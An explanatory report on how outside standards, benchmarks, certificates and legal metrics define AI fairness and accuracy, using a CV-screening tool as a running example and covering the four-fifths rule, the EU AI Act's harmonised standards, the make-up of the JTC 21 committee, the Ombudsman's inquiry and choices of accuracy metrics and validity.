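# Relying on outside standards to define AI quality and fairness: technical tests, gaming and compliance on paper

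## What it means to let an outside body define AI quality or fairness

Organisations that build or use AI systems regularly have to assure others that a system is good, safe or fair. They can define those words themselves, but they often rely on an outside body's definition instead and point to a published standard, a public test, a certificate or a metric in a law. A standard here means a published set of requirements, written by someone other than the organisation being assessed, that an assessor can use to judge a system or an organisation.

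Suppose an employer buys software that scores CVs, and no person reads the low-scoring ones. An applicant who hears nothing back asks whether the tool is fair. The employer could explain what fairness means for this job, defend that view and collect evidence for it. That is slow, and a sceptic has little reason to trust a definition the employer chose for itself. It is much quicker to cite a number prescribed by law, the tool's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems) or the certificate on the vendor's website. This can also bring a legal advantage. In the European Union, a company that meets certain official standards earns a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

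The goal a standard should secure is usually broad. Charlotte Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. She takes from the 1964 Civil Rights Act one question for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. A standard has to turn a question like that into something an assessor can check.

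### A worked example: the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool advances, so it is 50% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

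US agencies have long compared this ratio with a fixed threshold, the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, which means that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths, so the employer passes, because the rule covers only ratios below that. If the employer had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which agencies would generally have treated as a sign of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

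Demographic parity is a stricter test. It requires equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of 1, so the tool would have to advance 50 women alongside the 50 men. The same 200 decisions therefore pass one test and fail the other. Neither result depends on which men and women are selected. An employer that chose 50 men and 50 women at random would achieve perfect parity without learning anything about who can do the job.

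Under US law, an employer can still defend a selection procedure that produces a low ratio. Once a plaintiff shows that the procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. The Uniform Guidelines gave employers an accepted method for proving this.

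That method may not last. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July 2026, after a Justice Department opinion of 9 June called them unlawful and unconstitutional. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with a final rule tentatively scheduled for November and an effective date in January 2027. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. Because the statute remains in force, an employer could still lose a disparate-impact case after the guidelines were withdrawn, and would have less official guidance on how to defend one. Anyone who relies on an outside standard runs the risk that its owner will withdraw it while the legal duty remains.

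### From the goal to the system in use

Several steps separate the goal "hire fairly" from a tool that sorts real applicants. Someone writes the goal down as a standard. Someone else picks a metric, a rule that turns observations of the system into a number, and then designs a test with data, a threshold and a procedure. The test leads to a verdict, which people rely on when they put the system to use.

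Different groups are usually responsible for these steps. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns laws to governments and multilateral organisations, standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, tools and metrics to academics, researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. Agarwal and Nene built the framework because they saw that a law such as the European Union's 2024 AI Act may demand a fairness assessment without specifying how to do one, so assessors do it inconsistently.

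An assessment can miss something important at every step, starting with the writing of the standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element can't assure buyers that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The four-fifths rule leaves a similar gap in hiring. It compares selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity, but not by disability, which Burrows lists among the grounds on which automated tools can shut out qualified people. A tool could therefore reject every disabled applicant without changing any of the rule's ratios.

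When engineers turn a standard into a metric, the core of what they would call technical translation, they tend to drop the words that need judgement. "No unjustified disadvantage" becomes a ratio of selection rates, which doesn't show whether a disadvantage is justified. This can reduce the metric's validity, the degree to which it measures the goal it stands in for.

A test can be poor even when its metric is sound. The tester has to decide whose applications to count, and a vendor might pool the applicants of all its customers, in which case the average would hide one employer's lopsided results. Small samples also make the ratio unstable. If five of ten men and four of ten women advance, the ratio is the familiar 0.8, but if one fewer woman advances, it drops to 0.6.

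The verdict then omits most of what the test found. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.0 both pass, and ratios of 0.79 and 0.3 both fail. A certificate leaves out even more. Certification bodies publish each certificate's scope, meaning the activities the assessor looked at, but a buyer who sees only a logo on a sales page will not know the scope.

Carnahan and Phelps note that an inspection generally shows only that the inspected items, or the batch they came from, meet the requirements. With software, the system people actually use may differ from the one tested, because the vendor can update the model after the test and the employer can raise the score an applicant needs. The usual remedy is surveillance, which in this field means repeating the checks to keep the original verdict valid. For example, the US communications regulator requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to keep testing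 samples from suppliers or the market and to report the results each year.

### Kinds of outside yardstick

People use "standard" loosely for several different things. The table gives one AI example of each.

| Kind | Example | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI | The organisation's procedures and records |
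| Performance standard | India's TEC 57050:2023, for assessing and rating AI fairness | The behaviour of the system |
| Public benchmark | Hugging Face's LLM Safety Leaderboard, for large language models | The model's answers to a fixed set of tasks |
| Mandated audit metric | The impact ratios that New York City's law on hiring software requires | Outcomes for different groups of applicants |
| Voluntary framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How the organisation identifies and handles risks, if it asks anyone to look |

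A performance standard specifies what a product must do but not how the maker must achieve it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter, even if steel would work as well. India's fairness standard is a performance standard because the assessor rates the AI system itself. Some technical documents cover only measurement. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for instance, gives methods for measuring how well a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) performs, but an organisation that follows them must still decide what level of performance is acceptable.

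A management-system standard works differently, and buyers can easily misread it. The auditor checks whether the organisation has and follows the policies and procedures that the standard requires, not whether any one product is good. Workday (2025), a large vendor of personnel software, announced in June of that year that it had gained ISO 42001 accreditation and an independent attestation of its alignment with the NIST framework. Two outside firms, Schellman and Coalfire, did the assessments. In a separate account, Workday linked both results to its governance, with the ISO credential reflecting the quality of its responsible-AI programme and the NIST attestation reflecting its approach to risk. Workday went further in the press release, claiming that the step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it deals with AI risks to fundamental rights and safety.

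A year later, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the company had to face claims that its software had unlawfully screened out job applicants at other companies. The decision lets the case proceed but does not find Workday liable. It also doesn't discredit the certificates, since a company can run a well-documented programme and still ship a tool that disadvantages some people. But an employer that wants to know whether the tool treats its own applicants fairly would need evidence about which applicants it selects, and neither certificate was designed to provide that.

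Benchmarks are the loosest fit for the word "standard". Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, adopt a NIST definition on which a standard is technical, rests on consensus and draws its authority from subject experts, often through a recognised body. ISO, the international standards organisation, has voting procedures and rules about balanced representation. A benchmark needs none of this, so anyone can publish one. New benchmarks appear constantly, and experts have not agreed on which suits which purpose, so a company can choose the tests on which it looks good. Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations of other technologies check whether a product meets an agreed standard, while AI evaluations often come before any agreement and take its place.

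Abdu and Jacobs illustrate the result with the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where visitors can tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness", "Privacy" and "Non-toxicity". The leaderboard is useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but our employer would still learn very little about its 200 applicants from a language model's fairness score. Abdu and Jacobs also stress that AI companies help design and promote the evaluations that governments and customers use to judge them. A test written by the company being assessed is not really an outside one, even if the company calls it a standard.

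The NIST framework is the least demanding. It is voluntary guidance on managing risk, and an organisation can adopt it without telling anyone. But a firm can still pay for an outside opinion on whether it follows the guidance, as Workday did for its attestation, and customers may well read the result as if it were a certificate.

### Who does the assessing

Writing a standard and checking a system against it are separate tasks, and different organizations can do them. For example, a vendor can test its own product against an international standard, and an outside auditor can check a company against promises the company wrote itself.

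NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* sorts assessors by their relation to the product. The first party is generally the supplier, and the second party is the purchaser or user. A third party is independent of both and has no interest in their dealings. Governments also have a role where a regulation sets the requirements. For the CV-screening tool, the vendor's own bias test is a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. If the employer tests the tool on last year's applications before signing the contract, that is a second-party assessment. A third-party audit requires an auditor who neither built the tool nor uses it.

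Which label applies depends on what is being assessed. If a regulator asks about the employer's whole hiring process, including the tool, the employer is assessing its own work, and its report deserves the same caution as the vendor's.

Self-assessment can sometimes be enough. Carnahan and Phelps say that organisations generally use a supplier's declaration, in which the maker itself states that its product conforms, where a failure would do little harm, where there are suitable penalties for selling products that fall short, or where someone can take such products off the market. A third party may give more confidence because the rules require it to be impartial and free of commercial pressure. An accreditation body separately assesses whether the third party is competent. The conditions for relying on a supplier's declaration seem doubtful for hiring software. Penalties depend on somebody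 noticing a fault, and rejected applicants are badly placed to report one because they seldom learn why the tool turned them down.

### What a precise test buys and what it costs

One possible requirement for the employer is that the impact ratio must be at least 0.8. Another is that the tool must measure what the job requires.

Anyone with the applicant records can check the first requirement in a few minutes. Two auditors with the same records will get the same figure, and a buyer can compare vendors' figures. The second requirement comes much closer to what the rejected applicant was asking, but it takes far more work to check. It calls for a study of the job, evidence that links the tool's scores to later performance, and a judgement about which kinds of performance count, and competent auditors may still disagree.

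The central trade-off in relying on outside standards is that a precise test is easy to check and its results are easy to compare, but it covers less of the goal, and an organisation can more easily satisfy it without serving the goal at all. The employer whose tool advanced 39 women could meet the four-fifths threshold by advancing one more woman, picked at random. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become worse once people aim at it. With vague wording, an employer could claim that almost any tool measures what the job requires, and an outsider would have little to check the claim against.

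## Who writes the standards, and what is gained and lost by leaving it to them

Two private organisations are largely responsible for turning the broad goals of the European Union's AI Act into requirements that an assessor can check. The Act, published in July 2024, places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software. Among other things, providers must manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't define what is suitable or appropriate for a given system. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. These are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of a law and cites in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

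Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained this approach in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

### From a request to a legal presumption

The procedure starts with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission names the legal requirements that the standards should cover. In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the Commission sent the first request for AI to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. The Commission lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

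CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts must apply through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, before joining the working groups that draft the text. Seven Commission officials observe the work. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't write them or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

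A finished draft goes to public enquiry, a consultation in which anyone can comment through the national bodies. Those bodies then hold a formal vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify it and the Commission reviews it against a checklist agreed with both organisations. Under the checklist, a standard must fit EU law without interpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

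Under Article 40 of the Act, a standard brings the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. The presumption moves the burden of proof. If the vendor of a CV-screening tool shows that it followed a cited standard, a regulator who disagrees has to prove that the tool breaks the law. Without a cited standard, the vendor would have to argue from the Act's own wording that its data and error rates were good enough. The presumption covers only the parts of the Act that an annex to the standard matches to its clauses, so a vendor that follows the standard on quality management gets no presumption about its data.

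Article 41 allows the European Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback. CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines when the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the standards it received proved inadequate.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The standards were not ready by then, and in June the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. In October their technical boards adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed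 drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

The boards promised to keep the process open, and the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry. But a trade union or disability group that spotted a flaw during the enquiry might not be able to get the first version changed. Companies will build their procedures around that version, and some of those procedures would be hard to change later.

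In November 2025, the European Commission also tried to change the law's timetable. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the duties would have begun within six or twelve months of a Commission decision that this support was ready. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates. This was sensible because, under the proposal, a committee that included the regulated companies would have helped determine when their duties began.

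The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, sets the fixed dates. It postponed the duties for hiring software and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

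For some products, the delay will last longer than the dates suggest. If a provider lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new duties start to apply to it, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A vendor could therefore launch a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep it exempt for years, although a vendor that regularly reworks its software might soon lose the exemption.

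The first standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, arrived shortly after the amendment. It covers the quality-management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. National bodies finished voting on it on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a shop's catalogue entry for it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records its adoption on 12 July and its legal effect from 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

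EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, Article 17, and concerns the provider's procedures, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its importance in declaring, "This standard changes everything." When the European Parliament updated its timeline on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only cited standard. The rest were in development, including those on data and accuracy, which matter more directly to an applicant rejected by a tool. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points their providers to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity.

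### What a shared committee offers

Despite the delays, there are good reasons to delegate this work. A legislature would struggle to write test procedures for every kind of high-risk system, and struggle even more to keep them up to date. People who build and test such systems know things that officials don't. Even Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a critic of handing decisions about fundamental rights to private bodies, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that laws would become even more complex if they had to contain all the technical details.

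A common standard also makes results comparable. If each vendor chose its own test for data quality, an employer would have to understand each test before comparing products, and regulators in different countries might judge the same evidence differently. The legal certainty probably helps small companies most. A multinational can pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means in the Act, but a start-up would rather have a document to follow.

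The other advantage is independence from any single developer. One test of this is JTC 21's handling of ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard to which Workday is certified. According to an anonymous expert in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the Act's quality-management standard. That would have suited companies already working to it, but ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, the expert said, companies could have weighed people's rights against profit.

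The companies didn't get what they wanted. JTC 21 went through the ISO text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and departed from the rest, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but offered no direct evidence. The episode suggests that a committee with many industry members can still reject industry's preferred text, at least when public officials are watching closely and the text plainly conflicts with the law.

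### Value choices that a legal review can't settle

Conflicts with the law are often much harder to see. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk from a system to an "acceptable" level. The Act gives no figure, so a committee may have to decide how much risk is acceptable or, more likely, which procedure a provider should follow to decide for itself. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, made a similar point in the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

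Older standards also contain value judgements. A committee that decides how quickly a toy may burn is deciding how much danger to a child is tolerable. But people broadly agree that burns are bad, and a laboratory can measure flames. They disagree much more about when a hiring tool treats someone unfairly. Researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights.

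Committees can avoid these arguments by standardising the process instead of the result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that focusing on process tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described how a company could complete every step a standard lists for finding and reducing bias in data while the harm remained. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance, so there may be no outsider to notice the problem.

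The European Commission's main answer is that it checks every standard before citing it. It told the Ombudsman that it ensures standards follow the proper procedure and match the law, but that it has no power to interfere further with their technical content. That check may not achieve much for an open-ended word like "acceptable". Suppose one draft let a vendor accept twice as much risk of wrongful rejection as another. Both could match the word "acceptable", and a reviewer who may check only for consistency with the law would have no clear ground for preferring the stricter one. The checklist doesn't resolve this, because it requires drafters to leave no room for arbitrary choices but also to avoid interpreting the law.

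### Who sits on JTC 21

If the drafters make value choices, it matters who they are. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own and published it in January 2025. Its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", adding people whom others described as members, and checking material such as speakers' profiles.

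| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not broken down | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 78 of the 143, or 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies alongside corporations partly because consultants don't have to reveal which clients they represent.

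The count has weaknesses, most of which the group acknowledged. It relied on what people wrote about themselves, and the researchers couldn't confirm every membership. The group saw no reason to expect a bias between individuals, but a consultant may have more to gain than a civil servant from advertising committee work on LinkedIn. The list was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200 and all 143 people on the list were genuine members, the share from corporations and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

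In the same reply, however, the Commission conceded the main point, that industry was still in the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of standards that are highly technical and need industry's input. It added that there were far more experts from civil society than in standards work for other safety laws, and that it had no official figures.

A year later the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It was citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. This figure and the earlier count could both be accurate. Membership may have changed, those who answered may differ from those who didn't, and some "independents" may be people whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have called consultants. The Commission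 gave no breakdown or response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence. National bodies cast the votes on drafts, and industry is well represented in those bodies too. In the Dutch AI committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and in the British one only two of 89 came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then learning that they all had the same line manager. Delegates have to present the position their national committee has agreed, which limits what any one employee can do at European level, but a company with staff in several countries can help shape several of those positions.

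Groups that speak for the public have fewer routes to influence. EU law gives a formal role in setting standards to four organisations, which represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, but none of them can vote. The EU funds them, paying an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the workers' organisation ETUC, but this money has to cover standards work on every subject, not only AI.

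Still, they have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil-society experts also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts by participating actively in the debates. That seems plausible, because the process depends on consensus and few people may be closely involved. One officer on a national AI committee estimated that only about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the text. In a group that small, any well-prepared member can accomplish a lot, whether they work for an advocacy group or for Microsoft.

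### What the courts decided about these standards

Private bodies own the text of harmonised standards and usually sell it. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this arrangement harder to defend.

In the first case, James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued a supplier over crushed rock that had caused a building in Dublin to crack, and the parties disagreed about a harmonised standard for such rock. In 2016 the Court held that the standard was part of EU law even though a private organisation had written it, so the Court could interpret it. The Court relied on the Commission's request for the standard, the legal effects the standard gained when it was cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission's duty to keep the standards bodies under "detailed monitoring".

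The second case followed from that logic. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission. It held that people must be able to see the law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of it.

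Getting a standard from the Commission can still take months. A lawyer requested a set of standards on 31 May 2024, less than three months after the ruling, and had to seek a review of the initial response in November. The European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) answered that second application. On the Court's reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since its citation in October 2026, so a small vendor should be able to request a copy from the Commission. If it needs one quickly, it will probably have to buy it.

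The 2024 ruling did not decide whether the public has a similar right to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as Anjinho observed in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission holds that the public has no such right. It argues that drafts aren't yet law because they have no legal effects before citation, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

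This is a defensible reading of the ruling, but it means citizens gain a right to read a standard only after the important choices in it have been made. The public enquiry helps by letting people see and comment on a draft, but they can't learn from it which company proposed a clause or what alternatives the committee rejected.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working papers public, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She wrote that the Commission's January reply to the group, which had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies write and how they work, seemed hard to reconcile with the case law.

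In its February 2026 reply, the Commission still held that the technical content was a matter for CEN and CENELEC, but it now accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and confirmed its duty to monitor the process in detail. It resisted applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with much of the expertise the committee needs.

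That is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but a weak one to disclosing those conflicts. A Microsoft engineer could keep a seat on JTC 21 even if the public knew who employed them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the committee's website and public newsletter as signs of unusual openness. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) does help outsiders follow the work, but it warns readers not to treat it as the official position of the bodies it covers.

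Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to bring in more of civil society. The decision largely went against the complaint on these points. Anjinho was less satisfied with transparency and suggested several ways the Commission could use its influence to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

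The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act on her suggestions, and the Commission may be reluctant to press CEN and CENELEC while their standards are already late. But most of the AI Act standards were unfinished in late October, so greater openness could still let outsiders influence what they require.

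## Turning a written requirement into a technical test

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". That phrase doesn't specify a test that the vendor of a CV-screening tool could run, and by late October 2026 the European Commission had cited no standard on accuracy. Someone still has to define accuracy for this tool by deciding what to count, whose applications to test it on, and what result is good enough.

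Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices that determine whether a model counts as accurate: the metrics, the balance between them, the data and the threshold. Before making these choices, the tester has to decide what the clause means and what the tool is for. The tester also has to settle on a test procedure. The table treats the balance between metrics as part of choosing them.

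| Step | Decision for the CV-screening tool | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the clause | What "accuracy" covers in Article 15 | The Commission, in its request to the standards bodies, and the courts if someone disputes it |
| Choose what to measure | Whether the tool should copy recruiters or find people who will do the job well | The vendor, when it writes down the tool's intended purpose |
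| Choose a metric | How to count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances | The vendor's engineers, who must justify the choice in the technical documentation |
| Choose the data | Which past applications to use, with which outcomes | The vendor, within the limits of what its customers recorded |
| Set a threshold | How many errors are acceptable | The vendor, unless a regulator later disagrees |
| Fix the procedure | The software version, the number of runs and the treatment of uncertainty | The vendor's engineers or a laboratory |

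The vendor has a hand in five of the six decisions, and for hiring software it will usually assess the result as well.

### One tool, two verdicts

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to the Commission's request for standards, which defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for and distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) supports this reading. The clause is therefore fairly clear, but the vendor has to say what the tool's task is.

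A vendor could defend either of two purposes for a hiring tool. If the tool is meant to save time by making the choices recruiters would have made, the obvious test compares its choices with those of past recruiters. If it is meant to find people who will be good at the job, the test should use later job performance.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 past applications, of which its recruiters advanced 200 and rejected 800. The tool also advances 200, including 150 that the recruiters advanced. The tool and the recruiters therefore agree on 900 applications (150 advanced and 750 rejected), or 90%. If the vendor has set a threshold of 85%, the tool passes.

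The employer later hired 60 of the people its recruiters advanced. After a year, managers rated 30 of them as good performers. The tool would have advanced 40 of the 60, including 18 good performers, and rejected 20, including 12 good performers. It was right about the 18 good performers it would have advanced and the 8 others it would have rejected. That is 26 of 60, or 43%, so the same tool fails if the threshold is 65%.

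Sixty people is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 31% to 56%. The employer has good reason to doubt that the tool reaches 65%, but it can't conclude that the tool is worse than a coin toss.

A tool could also fail the first test but deserve to pass the second, if it often disagrees with recruiters because it spots good people they overlooked. The second test might not reveal this, because nobody knows how the other 940 applicants would have performed. The recruiters' choices cover all 1,000 applicants, but they reflect whatever prejudices the recruiters had.

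### How the later choices change the result

Even if everyone accepts the recruiters' choices as the standard, the 90% figure makes the tool look better than it is, because a tool that rejected every applicant would match those choices 80% of the time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate.

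Other metrics handle this better. Recall here means the share of the recruiters' choices that the tool also advanced, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. Balanced accuracy averages the tool's agreement with the recruiters on acceptances (75%) and on rejections (750 of 800, or about 94%), which gives 84%. On the same 1,000 decisions, the tool passes the 85% threshold on plain accuracy, narrowly fails it on balanced accuracy and clearly fails it on recall.

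The right metric depends on how much harm each error does. If a recruiter reads every CV the tool rejects, a wrong rejection wastes some time. If nobody reads them, a wrong rejection ends the applicant's chances, so recall matters much more. An engineer can account for this in the metric by giving wrong rejections more weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes people can compare the two harms on one scale, which is open to dispute. Someone at the vendor would have to decide how many wasted interviews equal one lost chance of a job.

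The test data can hide errors too. The Act's documentation rules require developers to report accuracy for particular groups, and with small samples these figures are as unstable as impact ratios. Developers often try to give the test data the same mix of people as the full dataset. When they have to match several characteristics, they may get the share of women and the share of older people right but distort the share of older women. The test could then miss discrimination against older women.

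A natural way to set the threshold is to compare the tool with a person, but it isn't obvious whether that should be the average recruiter or the best one. The tool's role also matters. In the melanoma case, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to be as good.

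The procedure needs care because many AI systems can give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, note that engineers can suppress this variation in a laboratory, but the test may then not reflect real use. They propose defining a reproducible result as one whose measured properties stay stable under controlled changes, and having laboratories report how much results vary between runs. The vendor should also commit to its choices before running the test, because otherwise it could calculate all three metrics above and publish only the 90% figure.

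### Validity

A vendor needs some basis for these choices other than whether the tool passes. Measurement theory, which developed largely in psychology and education, provides one. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, applies it to computer systems. The paper starts from constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a defendant's risk of reoffending or an applicant's suitability for a job. A tester has to infer a construct from things that are observable, and a metric is valid to the extent that the assumptions behind that inference hold.

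Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give similar results. A CV tool that simply rewarded long CVs would be highly reliable, because it would give the same CV the same score every time, but length is a poor indicator of suitability.

They describe several kinds of evidence for validity. The weakest is face validity, which means that the measure looks plausible. Both of the vendor's tests have it. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct. A manager's rating might fall short by reflecting sales figures but ignoring the help someone gives to colleagues. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with others that people already trust. The employer could check this by comparing the tool's scores with results from a work-sample test, in which applicants do a piece of the job.

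A measure also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't track the wrong things. If the tool's scores mostly reflect which university people attended, and recruiters favoured the same universities, the 90% agreement is poor evidence that the tool can judge suitability. Predictive validity concerns how well scores predict later outcomes, and the 43% result counts against the tool. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. If the vendor trains its tool to agree with recruiters, the tool's choices will enter next year's records, and the next version will learn from them.

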